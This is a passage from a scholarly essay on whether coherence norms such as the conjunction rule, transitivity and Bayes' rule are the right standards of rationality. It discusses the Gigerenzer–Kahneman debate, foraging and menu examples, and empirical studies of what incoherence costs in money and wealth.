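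Hertwig also warned against comparing separate groups at all. Michael Birnbaum had used the method to show that one group rates 9 as larger than another group rates 221, because people who see only the 9 compare it with other small numbers. The warning is sound for vague rating scales but applies less here, since "how many out of 100" means the same to both groups.

The joint experiments count against the claim that stating the problem in frequencies is enough to remove the error, but Gigerenzer had already denied making that claim. In 1996 he wrote that frequency judgments could undoubtedly fail, and that the useful question was when and why.

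### Base rates

Researchers had a similar argument about base rates, or how common something is before one considers the particular case. In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups the same short descriptions of people. They told one group that the descriptions were drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the second group should have judged each person more likely to be an engineer than the first group did. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, even about a man called Dick, whose description gave no clue to his profession.

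Gigerenzer objected that the researchers had made the descriptions up, so the base rates mattered only to participants who believed in the random draw. He, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank had participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, and their judgments came closer to Bayes' rule than to neglect of the base rates. Gigerenzer wrote that the neglect had disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky replied that in his own data the judgments still deviated from the Bayesian answers by 6.6% to 15.5%. Both descriptions are defensible, because the participants used the base rates, but not fully.

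Frequencies made a larger difference in a medical problem. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Participants estimate the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease. Of 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School, 18% gave the Bayesian answer of about 2%, and almost half said 95%. The problem is easier when stated as numbers of people. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so roughly one positive result in 51 is correct. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave the problem to Stanford students, 12% gave the Bayesian answer to the original version and 76% to a version with frequencies. The frequency version also supplied some information missing from the original, though most of the improvement came from the format.

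Gigerenzer's group counts these answers as successes because they agree with Bayes' rule, so they are an odd argument against the rule. The group's stronger point is that a person has to check whether the numbers fit the situation before calculating. Gigerenzer imagines a parent who knows that in 100 years a crocodile has killed one child in the river, while a dozen children have died falling from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate the neighbour's child. Raising the river's count from one to two would still make it look safer than the trees, but a sensible parent will suspect that crocodiles have moved in. A Bayesian can agree if she gave that possibility some probability beforehand. A parent who sends her child into the river has used the wrong model of the river, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which model to use.

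### Whether single events have probabilities

Gigerenzer's most direct challenge to the norm comes from frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a long series of cases. For a frequentist such as the mathematician Richard von Mises, it makes no sense to speak of the probability that one particular person will die, and the same reasoning applies to the probability that Linda is a bank teller. In 1991 Gigerenzer concluded that choosing "feminist bank teller" did not violate probability theory as frequentists understand it, though he accepted that it violated Bayesian theory.

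Kahneman and Tversky called this position "normative agnosticism", the refusal to say that any judgment about a single case is right or wrong. They thought it plainly mistaken. Most people would agree that a patient is more likely to die within a year than within a week. Gigerenzer replied that the conjunction rule doesn't apply to every case just because people follow it in one. If the patient is already close to death, a sensible person may say "within a week", because she takes the question to be whether the patient will die this week or later in the year. But on that reading the two periods don't overlap, so her answer doesn't violate the conjunction rule, and a defender of the rule can accept the example.

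Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, found Gigerenzer's position milder than this charge suggests. Gigerenzer told him in private correspondence that he did not reject all norms for single cases. He meant only that statistical norms do not apply automatically, and that researchers who use them to diagnose errors should justify them. Gigerenzer had not made this clear in his published reply of 1996. There he objected to "imposing" one philosophy of probability on participants, without saying whether he thought the philosophy was wrong or merely optional.

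Vranas agrees that researchers should justify their norms, but thinks they can. People have degrees of confidence in single events, even if a frequentist may refuse to call these "probabilities", and one can ask whether they ought to obey the laws of probability. Besides the Dutch book and representation theorems, Vranas cites a theorem that James Joyce published in 1998, which shows that whenever a person's degrees of confidence break the laws of probability, some coherent set would be more accurate whatever turns out to be true.

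Suppose a student is 10% confident that Linda is a bank teller and 30% confident that she is a feminist bank teller. Compare her with someone who gives 20% to each, and measure inaccuracy by squared error, so that lower is better:

| What is true of Linda | Error of 10% and 30% | Error of 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| She is a feminist bank teller | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| She is a bank teller but not a feminist | 0.90 | 0.68 |
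| She is not a bank teller | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The coherent student does better in every case. A coherent set of beliefs does not always beat an incoherent one, as the example of HIV and AIDS showed. But the theorem supports the conjunction rule by Gigerenzer's own standard of correspondence, here accuracy, without relying on trades or bookmakers. It also applies to single events as well as to series.

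Gigerenzer told Vranas that a norm needs a justification for each problem, and that Vranas had not shown why Dutch books and representation theorems apply to the Linda problem. Vranas answered that these arguments never depend on what the statements are about, so anyone who wants to exempt the Linda problem has to say which step fails. Vranas's answer seems right for students who were reporting their confidence, but it leaves open how many students were doing so.

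Gigerenzer's strongest evidence that people themselves distinguish single events from frequencies comes from a study of confidence. He, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked 80 people general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities was larger. Their confidence in each answer averaged 67%, but only about 53% of the answers were right, a gap researchers call overconfidence. When the same people estimated how many of the last 50 questions they had got right, their estimates averaged 52%.

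The participants' frequency estimates were not overconfident, but they conflicted with their confidence in individual answers. Someone who is 67% sure of each of 50 answers should expect about 33 to be right, but the participants expected 26. A frequentist sees nothing wrong with this, because she does not consider the 67% a probability. A Bayesian would say that the participants held two incompatible opinions of their own knowledge, and that the frequency question elicited the better one.

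### Whether abler people give the coherent answer

Keith Stanovich and Richard West used differences between people as evidence about which norm applies. They reasoned that if the usual answer to the Linda problem came from a clever reading of the question, abler students should give it more often. In work they reviewed in 2000, students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, were instead more likely to obey the conjunction rule. Stanovich and West took this as a sign that the rule was the right standard and the usual answer a mistake. On some base-rate problems, though, higher-scoring students were no more likely to give the Bayesian answer, so the method does not always support the textbook norm.

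One reply is that students who do well on tests are also good at guessing what the tester wants. They may recognise the Linda problem as an exercise in probability and use the mathematical meaning of "probable", while others answer as they would answer a friend. Tversky and Kahneman's interviews fit this reply quite well. After accepting the conjunction rule, one student said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

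Another reply is that able people can all make the same mistake. Gigerenzer had made a similar complaint when Kahneman and Tversky appealed to the views of the public. He found it puzzling to defend a norm by citing the same intuitions that were supposed to violate it. Stanovich and West's evidence is less open to this complaint because it concerns who accepts the rule as well as how many do, but it is still indirect.

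Training in statistics, like ability, reduces violations of the conjunction rule, but the size of the effect depends on the task. When the two statements about Linda appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule, compared with 89% of students with no statistics background. In the rating task with only the two statements, 36% of trained graduate students broke it, compared with 82% of undergraduates. The doctoral students certainly knew the rule but seem not to have noticed that it applied, so their errors are hard to explain as a considered rejection of it.

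### Whether the dispute is only rhetorical

Samuels, Stich and Bishop argued in 2002 that, without the exaggeration, the two sides agree on nearly everything. Both accept that people make systematic errors on some problems and do well on others, and that the format of the question matters. Much of this is true. Gigerenzer promised in a title to make cognitive illusions "disappear", but in 1996 he accused Kahneman and Tversky of distorting his view by taking him to mean all illusions. In the same exchange, Kahneman and Tversky began to write "conjunction effect" instead of "conjunction fallacy", and he thanked them for the change.

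Even without the exaggeration, the two sides disagree about explanation. Gigerenzer complains that "representativeness" is too vague to be tested. Researchers attribute neglect of base rates to representativeness, and they can attribute too much reliance on base rates to anchoring, the habit of staying close to a starting figure. He wants models that predict which will happen. Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers can measure representativeness without defining it in advance, by asking people how well a description fits. They collected such rankings for Linda, so the idea is partly testable, but it would not have predicted that the effect would vanish when Mellers and colleagues took away the unrelated groups.

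Gigerenzer rejects the attempt to reconcile the two sides because he thinks they disagree about what counts as rational. On the Linda problem this is only partly true. Much of his argument is that participants meant something else by "probable", or that the researchers left out an assumption, and someone who thinks the laws of probability bind everyone can accept both points. The two sides disagree about a student who understands that the question is about how confident she is, sees both statements, and still ranks "feminist bank teller" higher. Kahneman and Tversky say she has made a mistake. Gigerenzer says that the conjunction rule is not a general norm for single events, but he has not explained what would make her answer a good one.

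## Whether successful behaviour is incoherent or only described too coarsely

Arkes and colleagues think that agents sometimes do well by breaking a coherence norm, which they call adaptive incoherence. The Linda problem gives no example of this, but they describe an animal choosing where to feed, a guest deciding whether to take an apple, and employers checking whether their staff have cheated. A defender of coherence can answer that these agents only seem to break a norm, because the description of their options is too coarse.

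### The forager

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that an animal can prefer in a circle while doing everything it can to survive. As Arkes and colleagues summarise the model, the animal has to get through the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, burns one unit in each period and dies if it reaches zero. It can feed in three places. Patch A yields two units half the time and has no predators. B yields two units 55% of the time and C 75% of the time, but at both the animal runs a small risk of being eaten. (Their summary gives B and C the same risk, apparently a misprint, since C would then be better than B in every respect.)

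When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices are intransitive, but Arkes and colleagues remark that avoiding death matters more than transitivity.

Whether the animal's preferences form a cycle depends on its energy reserves, which the definition of transitivity leaves out. But reserves alone can't explain the cycle, because an animal with reserves of 20 has the same reserves in all three choices and still prefers in a circle. Something else must differ between the choices, and Houston and colleagues say it is what the animal expects to find later. The patches on offer now affect those expectations, and a patch the animal doesn't use today can insure it against a run of bad luck.

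In a two-day example with invented numbers, suppose the animal can survive one day without food but not two, and chooses between the same two patches each day.

| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance of being killed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 12% |

If the animal eats on the first day, it cannot starve on the second, so it then goes to the safer patch. If it finds nothing on the first day, it needs the patch with the best chance of both eating and escaping. That chance is 40% at A, 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% at B and 0.88 × 0.9 = 79.2% at C.

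Now take an animal that has only A and B. If it starts at A, it eats with probability 0.4 and is then safe at A the next day. Otherwise it has to try B while hungry. Its chance of surviving both days is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.54 = 72.4%.

If it starts at B, it first has to escape the predators there, and its chance is

0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.54) = 73.4%.

The same calculation for the other pairs completes the circle:

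| Patches on offer both days | Chance of survival from each start | Better start |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 72.4%, B 73.4% | B |
| B and C | B 77.1%, C 78.2% | C |
| A and C | A 87.5%, C 86.2% | A |

Patch A is safe but will probably leave the animal hungry. The animal can risk hunger if C is there the next day, because C will very likely feed it. If it has only B to turn to, it does better to accept some danger on the first day. An animal that followed one fixed ranking on the first day, regardless of which patches were available, would choose wrongly in at least one pair and reduce its chance of survival by about one percentage point or more.

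Defenders of coherence norms reply that the table contains six options, not three. "A, with B to fall back on" is a different prospect from "A, with C to fall back on", since the first gives a 72.4% chance of survival and the second 87.5%. The animal ranks all six options by a single number, the chance of survival, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. They seem incoherent only if an observer calls both prospects "A".

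This reply succeeds because the difference it relies on affects the animal's survival. Holding the future fixed confirms this. If all three patches will be open tomorrow whichever pair is on offer today, starting at A gives 87.5%, C 86.2% and B 82.5%, which is a transitive ranking. An animal that still treated today's pair as a forecast would choose B over A and lose five percentage points. The circular choices therefore help only where today's patches predict tomorrow's. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) makes a similar point about menus that are correlated over time, where poor options today signal scarcity.

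It also makes the forager hard to exploit with a money pump. Suppose it is about to leave for A, and a trader offers it B instead for a small charge, then C instead of B, then A instead of C. If it treats each offer as a forecast, it will pay three times and end up where it began. But by the third offer it has seen three different pairs and has good reason to stop treating the latest one as permanent. Gustafsson's version in which the victim knows every offer in advance would fail, because an animal that knows tomorrow's patches ranks today's transitively.

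The trader could instead actually change tomorrow's patches with each swap. The animal would then move from A with B as its fallback to A with C as its fallback, and would be much better off. To return it to its starting position, the trader would have to take C away, and an animal that wants to survive would not agree to that.

In experiments with real animals, the description of a choice sometimes leaves out the animal's own condition. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* starts from the idea that an option's value depends on both its properties and the state of the chooser. A hungry bird and a well-fed one can therefore prefer different options without either being inconsistent. Experimenters cannot describe the options to a bird, so they train it by letting it sample them. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that including a plainly inferior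 option can leave animals with less energy by the end of training, and that they may then choose differently between the same two foods. Alex Kacelnik, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Lorena Pompilio explained apparent reversals of preference in hummingbirds and grey jays by such differences in state.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gives an example that involves no risk at all. A fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple in it. He would like the apple but takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. In symbols,

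c({nothing, apple}) = nothing,

c({nothing, apple, another apple}) = apple.

His choices violate Property Alpha, which requires that an apple chosen from a larger set also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. To satisfy the norm, he would have to either refuse an apple when there are several or be impolite and take the last one.

Under a fuller description, the guest likes an apple best if another is left for the next person, then nothing, then the last apple. This ranking is consistent. The two menus also now share only one option, "nothing", so no choice from them could violate Property Alpha. In Berg and Gigerenzer's example, a person who chooses from {a, b, c} and then from {c, d, e} can pick anything both times without violating the property, because she never faces the same two options twice.

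Sen goes further than relabelling the guest's options. He argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Unlike two contradictory sentences, taking an apple and leaving an apple conflict only if one assumes something about what the guest is trying to do. Berg and Gigerenzer note that Sen still defends "entailed consistency", which follows from a person's aims in a particular context.

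An older example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa supports him. A diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. A sensible explanation is that a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a good steak. The diner's choices have the same pattern as the guest's, but only the diner has learned something from the menu. Someone who was simply muddled by longer menus could also produce this pattern, for no good reason, so the choices alone don't distinguish these people.

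Arkes and colleagues add the environment to Sen's list, since the guest's behaviour also depends on how many apples there are and whether others have eaten. They suggest that he consistently follows one rule, which is to take the last item only when everyone else has had one. They say that behaviour can look inconsistent even when the strategy behind it is consistent. This is a good point, but it is very close to the coherence side's reply. If the guest's strategy is consistent, he is a poor example of incoherent behaviour that succeeds.

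Trading apples with him would not turn him into a money pump either. A host might charge him a small sum to add a second apple to the basket, let him take one, and then remove the other. He would have no reason to pay for the other apple to be put back, because he would already have politely taken one. If the host forced him to return his apple and began again, he would lose money, but so would a perfectly coherent person whose host kept taking her umbrella in the rain and selling it back to her.

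### The day-off rule

The employers in Gigerenzer and Hug's experiment look incoherent for a different reason. Given the same rule about weekend work and days off, they mostly checked the opposite cards from the employees. Which answer is correct depends on what the rule means:

| Reading of the rule | Cards that could reveal a violation |
|---|---|
| Everyone who works gets a day off | "Worked", "no day off" |
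| Only those who work get a day off | "Did not work", "day off" |
| Both, as in a bargain | All four |

The employees gave the right answer on the literal reading of the rule, and the employers gave the right answer on the second reading. If the rule is a bargain, each group checked only half of the cards that mattered, the half that could reveal cheating by the other side.

Even if these employers were looking for cheats, as Arkes and colleagues think, they could still have been using logic. Suppose an employer thinks that only people who worked may have a day off. To see why she should turn over the "did not work" card, she has to infer that this person had no day off if everyone kept to the bargain. That inference is modus tollens, the rule of logic that the employers supposedly ignored. Their goal explains which violations they cared about, but logic can still explain how they looked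 for them.

Arkes and colleagues also quote Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, who thought that using the norms of logic to study thinking had been fruitless. He may have been right about how people think, but that would not make the employers incoherent, since the experiment provides no evidence that any of them held two conflicting beliefs. It compared different people in different roles, and a person who chose different cards after changing roles would be answering two different questions, one about cheating by her boss and the other about cheating by her staff.

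The money-pump test hardly applies here because the task doesn't require anyone to state preferences. If an employer insists that a day off for a person who never worked breaks the rule as written, someone could win a bet against her. She would lose because she had misread the rule, as someone might misread a contract, and one explanation would be enough to stop her betting again.

### How far redescription can go

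In all three cases a fuller description removes the conflict. But redescription would also remove Mr S's cycle. He could count each of his three university posts as two different options, depending on the alternative. A full professorship chosen over an associate post would then be a different option from a full professorship turned down for an assistant post. As Gustafsson warned, without a limit on such redescription the norm would rule nothing out.

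Berg and Gigerenzer make the same complaint about whether options are labelled with dates. Suppose someone chooses an apple on Monday and an orange on Tuesday, with both fruits available each day. If the options are "apple on Monday" and "apple on Tuesday", she never faces the same choice twice, so she cannot be inconsistent. If they are just "apple" and "orange", her taste for variety counts as irrational. Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that the axioms are too loose or too strict depending on the labels, and that researchers should instead study how people decide and how well those methods work.

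The philosopher John Broome had already proposed a limit like Gustafsson's in *Weighing Goods* (1991), under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay home than visit Rome because sightseeing bores him. But if he has to choose between staying home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering because he thinks staying home would be cowardly.

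Maurice can say that staying at home after turning down a climb differs from staying at home after turning down Rome. Under Broome's rule, this defence works only if he has a good reason to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is such a reason, the two are different outcomes and his preferences contain no cycle. If it is not, they are the same outcome and he is irrational.

The rule also gives sensible results in the other cases. The forager's prospects count as different because one leaves it more likely to survive. For the guest, the last apple counts as different from an earlier one, provided that good manners are worth caring about. The date alone is no reason to prefer an orange, but having eaten an apple yesterday may be. Mr S. has a weaker case, because it is hard to see why a professorship should become better or worse depending on which other contract the dean had offered.

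Broome's proposal makes the norm depend on a judgment about what matters, as Sen says it must, so it is no longer the purely formal rule that Arkes and colleagues attack. They are right that one cannot judge the forager's or the guest's choices from the letters A, B and C alone. But they still need an example of someone who does well by being inconsistent about the things she has reason to care about, and none of their three cases provides one.

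Their appeal to consistent strategies has the same problem as free redescription. Mr S., who ignores small differences in salary, also follows a strategy consistently, but it loses him money. Judging a strategy therefore requires asking what it is for, as well as whether it is followed consistently.

How much detail a description needs may also depend on what it is used for. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) rejects the idea that one true theory of rationality settles whether transitivity holds, and argues that the place of transitivity in a model depends on the model's purpose. A biologist who wants to predict which patch an animal will visit can label the patches A, B and C and record that the animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. To judge whether the animal is choosing well, she also has to include what it will find tomorrow.

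Berg and Gigerenzer offer a more promising candidate for useful incoherence, adapted from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A shopper has a long catalogue and little time, so she looks only at the first and last items and takes the better of the two. She prefers a to b and b to c. If the catalogue starts with c and ends with b, she takes b, even though a is in the middle. If a comes first and c last, she takes a. Both catalogues contain the same goods and she has no reason to care about page numbers, so under Broome's rule "b on the last page" does not count as a separate option.

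A defender of coherence can still say that the shopper cares about her time and has really chosen a quick way of searching. That is reasonable if the likely gain from a longer search wouldn't justify the extra time and effort. But this defence applies the norm to how she chooses rather than to what she buys, and gives up the claim that her purchases must be consistent with one another.

A trader could make money from this shortcut, but not through a repeating cycle of trades. After she buys b, he can show her a beside it and charge her to exchange them, but she then has the one she prefers and will not pay to switch back. Whoever prints the catalogue is a greater threat to her, because they can put the most profitable items on the first and last pages.

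## What incoherence costs in practice

To find out whether incoherence makes people poorer or less healthy, Arkes and colleagues searched for people who had paid for it.

"How Bad Is Incoherence?" (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) reports a Web of Science search for articles that mentioned "money pump" or "Dutch book" together with some form of "transitive" or "intransitive". None of the 107 articles found described a real person who had been repeatedly exploited through circular choices among three or more options. The review also found no demonstrated cost in 200 publications on Property Alpha and related conditions. Hundreds of experiments have shown that people decide differently when the same facts are worded differently, but the only sign of a cost came from a few negotiation exercises in which the number of deals could affect business students' grades.

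In October 2011 a member of Arkes's team asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people less rich, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents proposed ten studies, and the team thought only one deserved a closer look. Participants in that study broke the conjunction rule in hypothetical bets, as students in Tversky and Kahneman's research had done in bets for real money.

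This is weaker evidence than it appears, because hardly anyone had looked for losses. An article can discuss money pumps and transitivity without offering anyone a trade. Arkes and colleagues suggest that many researchers thought the costs too obvious to need testing, and that others may have tested for costs, found none and not published. Their criterion was also demanding, since a person who loses money twice through incoherence and then learns better does not count as a money pump.

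### Preference reversals and arbitrage

The best evidence on learning comes from preference reversals, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described the effect in 1971 with pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | $4, with a chance of 35 in 36 | $1, with a chance of 1 in 36 | Win $3.86 |
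| Riskier | $16, with a chance of 11 in 36 | $1.50, with a chance of 25 in 36 | Win $3.85 |

Many people would rather play the safer of two bets but ask a higher price for the riskier one. A trader can exploit this through arbitrage, profiting from inconsistent prices. Arkes and colleagues imagine a woman with $2 who prefers the safer of two such bets but values it at $3 and the riskier one at $5.

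| Trade | Ticket she now holds | Her money |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the riskier ticket for $5 | Riskier | Owes $3 |
| She swaps it for the safer ticket, which she prefers | Safer | Owes $3 |
| She sells the safer ticket for $3 | None | $0 |

She has lost $2, the gap between her two prices. The scheme assumes that she would pay as much for a ticket as she would ask for it. But people often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, and those people might refuse the first trade.

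Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the norm they violate. Only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences then paid for it: Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), Chu and Chu (1990), Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), and Cherry and Shogren (2007). Arkes and colleagues summarise the results as follows:

| Experiment | Before arbitrage | After arbitrage |
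|---|---|---|
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren | Reversal rate of 33% | About half that after three rounds, under 5% after the ninth |
| Chu and Chu, at most two transactions | 39 reversals | 5 reversals |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on transactions | 55 reversals | 1 reversal after three transactions |
| Cherry and Shogren | Not given | Only 2 of 54 participants still reversed after three rounds |
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien | Few reversals | No fewer reversals, but each cost 39% less on average |

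Both sides can use these results. They support the claim that people don't remain money pumps for long, so nobody needs to train them out of a habit they will drop after a few losses. But participants did take losses at first, and they responded by becoming more coherent. If they had been benefiting from incoherence, they would have had no reason to give it up. In the 1985 experiment, people seem to have become only partly coherent. If their losses came from the gap between two prices, a smaller loss means that they moved the prices closer together without putting them in the right order.

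Without a trader to exploit their preference reversals, people learn less reliably to avoid them. James Cox and David Grether found that reversals dropped substantially over five rounds when people priced the bets in an auction. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found no decline over six contests for real money. In a third experiment, market experience removed the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the riskier bet but put a higher price on the safer one.

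People in the arbitrage experiments suffered quick, repeated losses with an obvious cause. Someone choosing a mortgage or a pension makes that choice only a few times in her life, and nobody shows her what a different choice would have earned. Her incoherence could last much longer than it did in the laboratory, though the experiments cannot show how much it would cost her.

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, makes a stronger claim about the same search. He writes that arbitrage or financial feedback made preference reversals and their costs largely disappear in more than 1,000 studies. But only four of those articles had tested for costs and a handful of others had given people feedback, so the rest provide no evidence on the question.

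### Economists' beliefs and participants' payoffs

Arkes and colleagues also cite two studies as positive evidence that coherence does not help. In the first, Nathan Berg, Guido Biele and Gigerenzer surveyed 125 people, almost all economists, at the 2006 meeting of the American Economic Association about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Respondents estimated how common the cancer is, how often the test is right, and how likely a man who tests positive is to have the disease. The researchers checked whether each person's estimates were consistent under Bayes' rule and compared the estimates with the medical evidence.

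Coherent estimates can still be inaccurate. Suppose an economist believes that 10% of men have the cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy men. By Bayes' rule, a man who tests positive would then have a 31% chance of having the cancer. If the economist says 31%, the four estimates are coherent, even if the first three are all wrong.

According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was exactly zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) report that consistent respondents' beliefs about prostate cancer risk were, if anything, less accurate than other respondents'.

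With 125 people, however, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.18. The survey is even weaker evidence about whether incoherence harms people. Berg and colleagues found that men's beliefs about the pros and cons of testing did not explain whether they said they had taken the test, and that advice from doctors and relatives mattered more than beliefs about cancer risks. If the men did not act on these beliefs, more coherent or accurate beliefs could not have improved their health much.

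The other study, by Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson, is the only one Arkes and colleagues knew of that tested whether incoherent people earn more. More than 800 people worked through 72 problems, and the researchers used three measures of whether their preferences stayed consistent over time. Those who violated time consistency and expected-utility theory earned more on average, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school.

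But people who earn more don't necessarily get more of what they want. Suppose one person always takes $10 today over $12 next month, and another sometimes waits and sometimes doesn't, for no particular reason. The inconsistent person will earn more, but only because the consistent one prefers to have her money early. None of the controls that Arkes and colleagues list measures patience. The study does show that consistency need not raise earnings, but a defender of coherence would expect that result, because the norm allows people to want things other than money.

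### What shoppers lose

Economists use revealed preference to measure incoherence in ordinary spending. If a shopper buys one basket of food when she could have afforded another, they infer that she likes the first at least as much. Suppose rice costs $2 a kilo and beans $1 in January, and the prices are reversed in February. She buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans in January, and 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans in February.

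| Basket | Cost in January | Cost in February |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg rice, 2 kg beans (bought in January) | $10 | $8 |
| 2 kg rice, 4 kg beans (bought in February) | $8 | $10 |

In January a shopper paid $10 for one basket when a second cost $8. In February she paid $10 for the second when the first cost $8. She seems to prefer the first basket in January and the second in February. A trader who bought each basket in the month it cost $8 and sold it to her for $10 in the other month would make $4 on sales of $20, or 20%.

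If her tastes did not change, she could have bought the February basket in January, liked it better and kept $2. A search for victims of a money pump would miss this loss, because nobody exploited her and she paid ordinary prices at an ordinary shop.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, applied this calculation to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 contradicted themselves at least once. The typical contradiction was worth about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household spending the average $213 a month. Poorer, older and less educated households had larger contradictions. Neither the title nor the abstract mentions transitivity, so Arkes and colleagues could easily have missed the paper with their search terms.

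Echenique and colleagues calculated the amount separately for each contradiction, and most pairs of months may contain none, so these figures do not mean that the average household loses $12.80 every month. They call the trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders exploit anyone. They could not rule out data errors as the source of the contradictions, since they knew the shelf prices but not every coupon. Their statistical test tends to miss real contradictions, but they had to cut the assumed size of the errors to a fifth before about 5% of the contradictions looked too large to be errors.

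A shopper's tastes can also change for good reasons, such as having guests in January who preferred rice. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) explains the senses in which the money someone could pump from a consumer measures how far she departs from maximising a stable utility function. If her utility function is not stable, a large departure need not be a mistake.

### Consistency and household wealth

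The strongest evidence linking coherence with success comes from a study in the Netherlands, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), which compared the consistency of people's choices in an experiment with their household wealth. Each of the 1,182 adults made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that varied from round to round. The computer would pay out only one account, chosen at random with equal chances, so a person could play safe by balancing the two or gamble on the one with better terms.

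The researchers scored each person by how much her budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. A score of 1 means no contradictions, and the shopper with the rice and beans would score 0.8. The average in the experiment was 0.881. People with more education or income scored higher, as did younger people and men.

Choi and colleagues' main analysis covered 517 households and used the score of whoever managed the household's finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher went with 18% more wealth. Other versions of the analysis gave 15% to 19%. If there were no link, one this strong would appear by chance in about 2% of such samples. The main analysis had to leave out households with negative wealth. Measuring wealth in euros instead of percentages let the researchers include them, but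 the link was then less certain.

The link between higher coherence scores and greater wealth barely changed after adjusting for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. People with higher scores were also more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law strongly favours, so better financial decisions could partly explain their greater wealth.

A high score does not prove good judgment, though. Someone who put every point into the same account in every round would get a perfect score, even though the other account sometimes offered the same chance of a larger prize. Choi and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient for good decisions. They also calculated a stricter score that penalises such choices. After they accounted for consistency, the stricter score added little information about wealth, though the estimate was imprecise.

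The main rival explanation for the link between consistency and wealth is that some people are better with numbers. Some of Choi and colleagues' participants took a three-question test of whether people check an intuitive but wrong answer. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and controlling for test scores somewhat weakened the link. A longer test of numerical ability might weaken it further. Wealth could also make people more consistent, for example by giving them practice with investments.

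If consistency is a general ability, people who are consistent in one setting should be consistent in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers made 22 choices like those in the Dutch experiment, and the researchers also had records of their meat and vegetable purchases over two years. The average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one setting did not predict her score in the other.

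In a second experiment with 302 customers, those who made more consistent choices about risk were also more consistent when dividing money with a stranger (a correlation of 0.41) and when choosing between ham and tomatoes (0.31). So the scores measure something that carries over across experimental tasks. It may be skill at this kind of task, since Chen and colleagues found that practice during the experiment, simple decision rules and cognitive ability all affected the scores.

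The supermarket scores may also be too noisy to show a link. The same shoppers' scores correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 between years, so they can hardly predict anything else. By one statistical test, 77% of customers came close to maximising a utility function in the experiment, but only 23% differed detectably from random shoppers in the supermarket. The Chinese results therefore don't refute the Dutch ones, but they make it risky to treat a score from 25 laboratory choices as a measure of how well someone runs her life.

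### Coherence as a sign of knowledge

Coherence also has some connection with accuracy, although several studies in the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent correlation between them. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, point out that these studies had too few participants to detect a correlation reliably, and that the studies' measure of coherence let opposite errors cancel out. For example, a person whose probabilities added up to 120% on one question and 80% on the next could look perfectly coherent.

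Collins and colleagues reanalysed an experiment from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), in which 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics. Suppose a student gives these probabilities for who was the first man on the moon:

| Statement | Her answer | Nearest coherent answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Armstrong | 70% | 60% | 100% |
| Buzz Aldrin | 40% | 30% | 0% |
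| One or the other | 80% | 90% | 100% |

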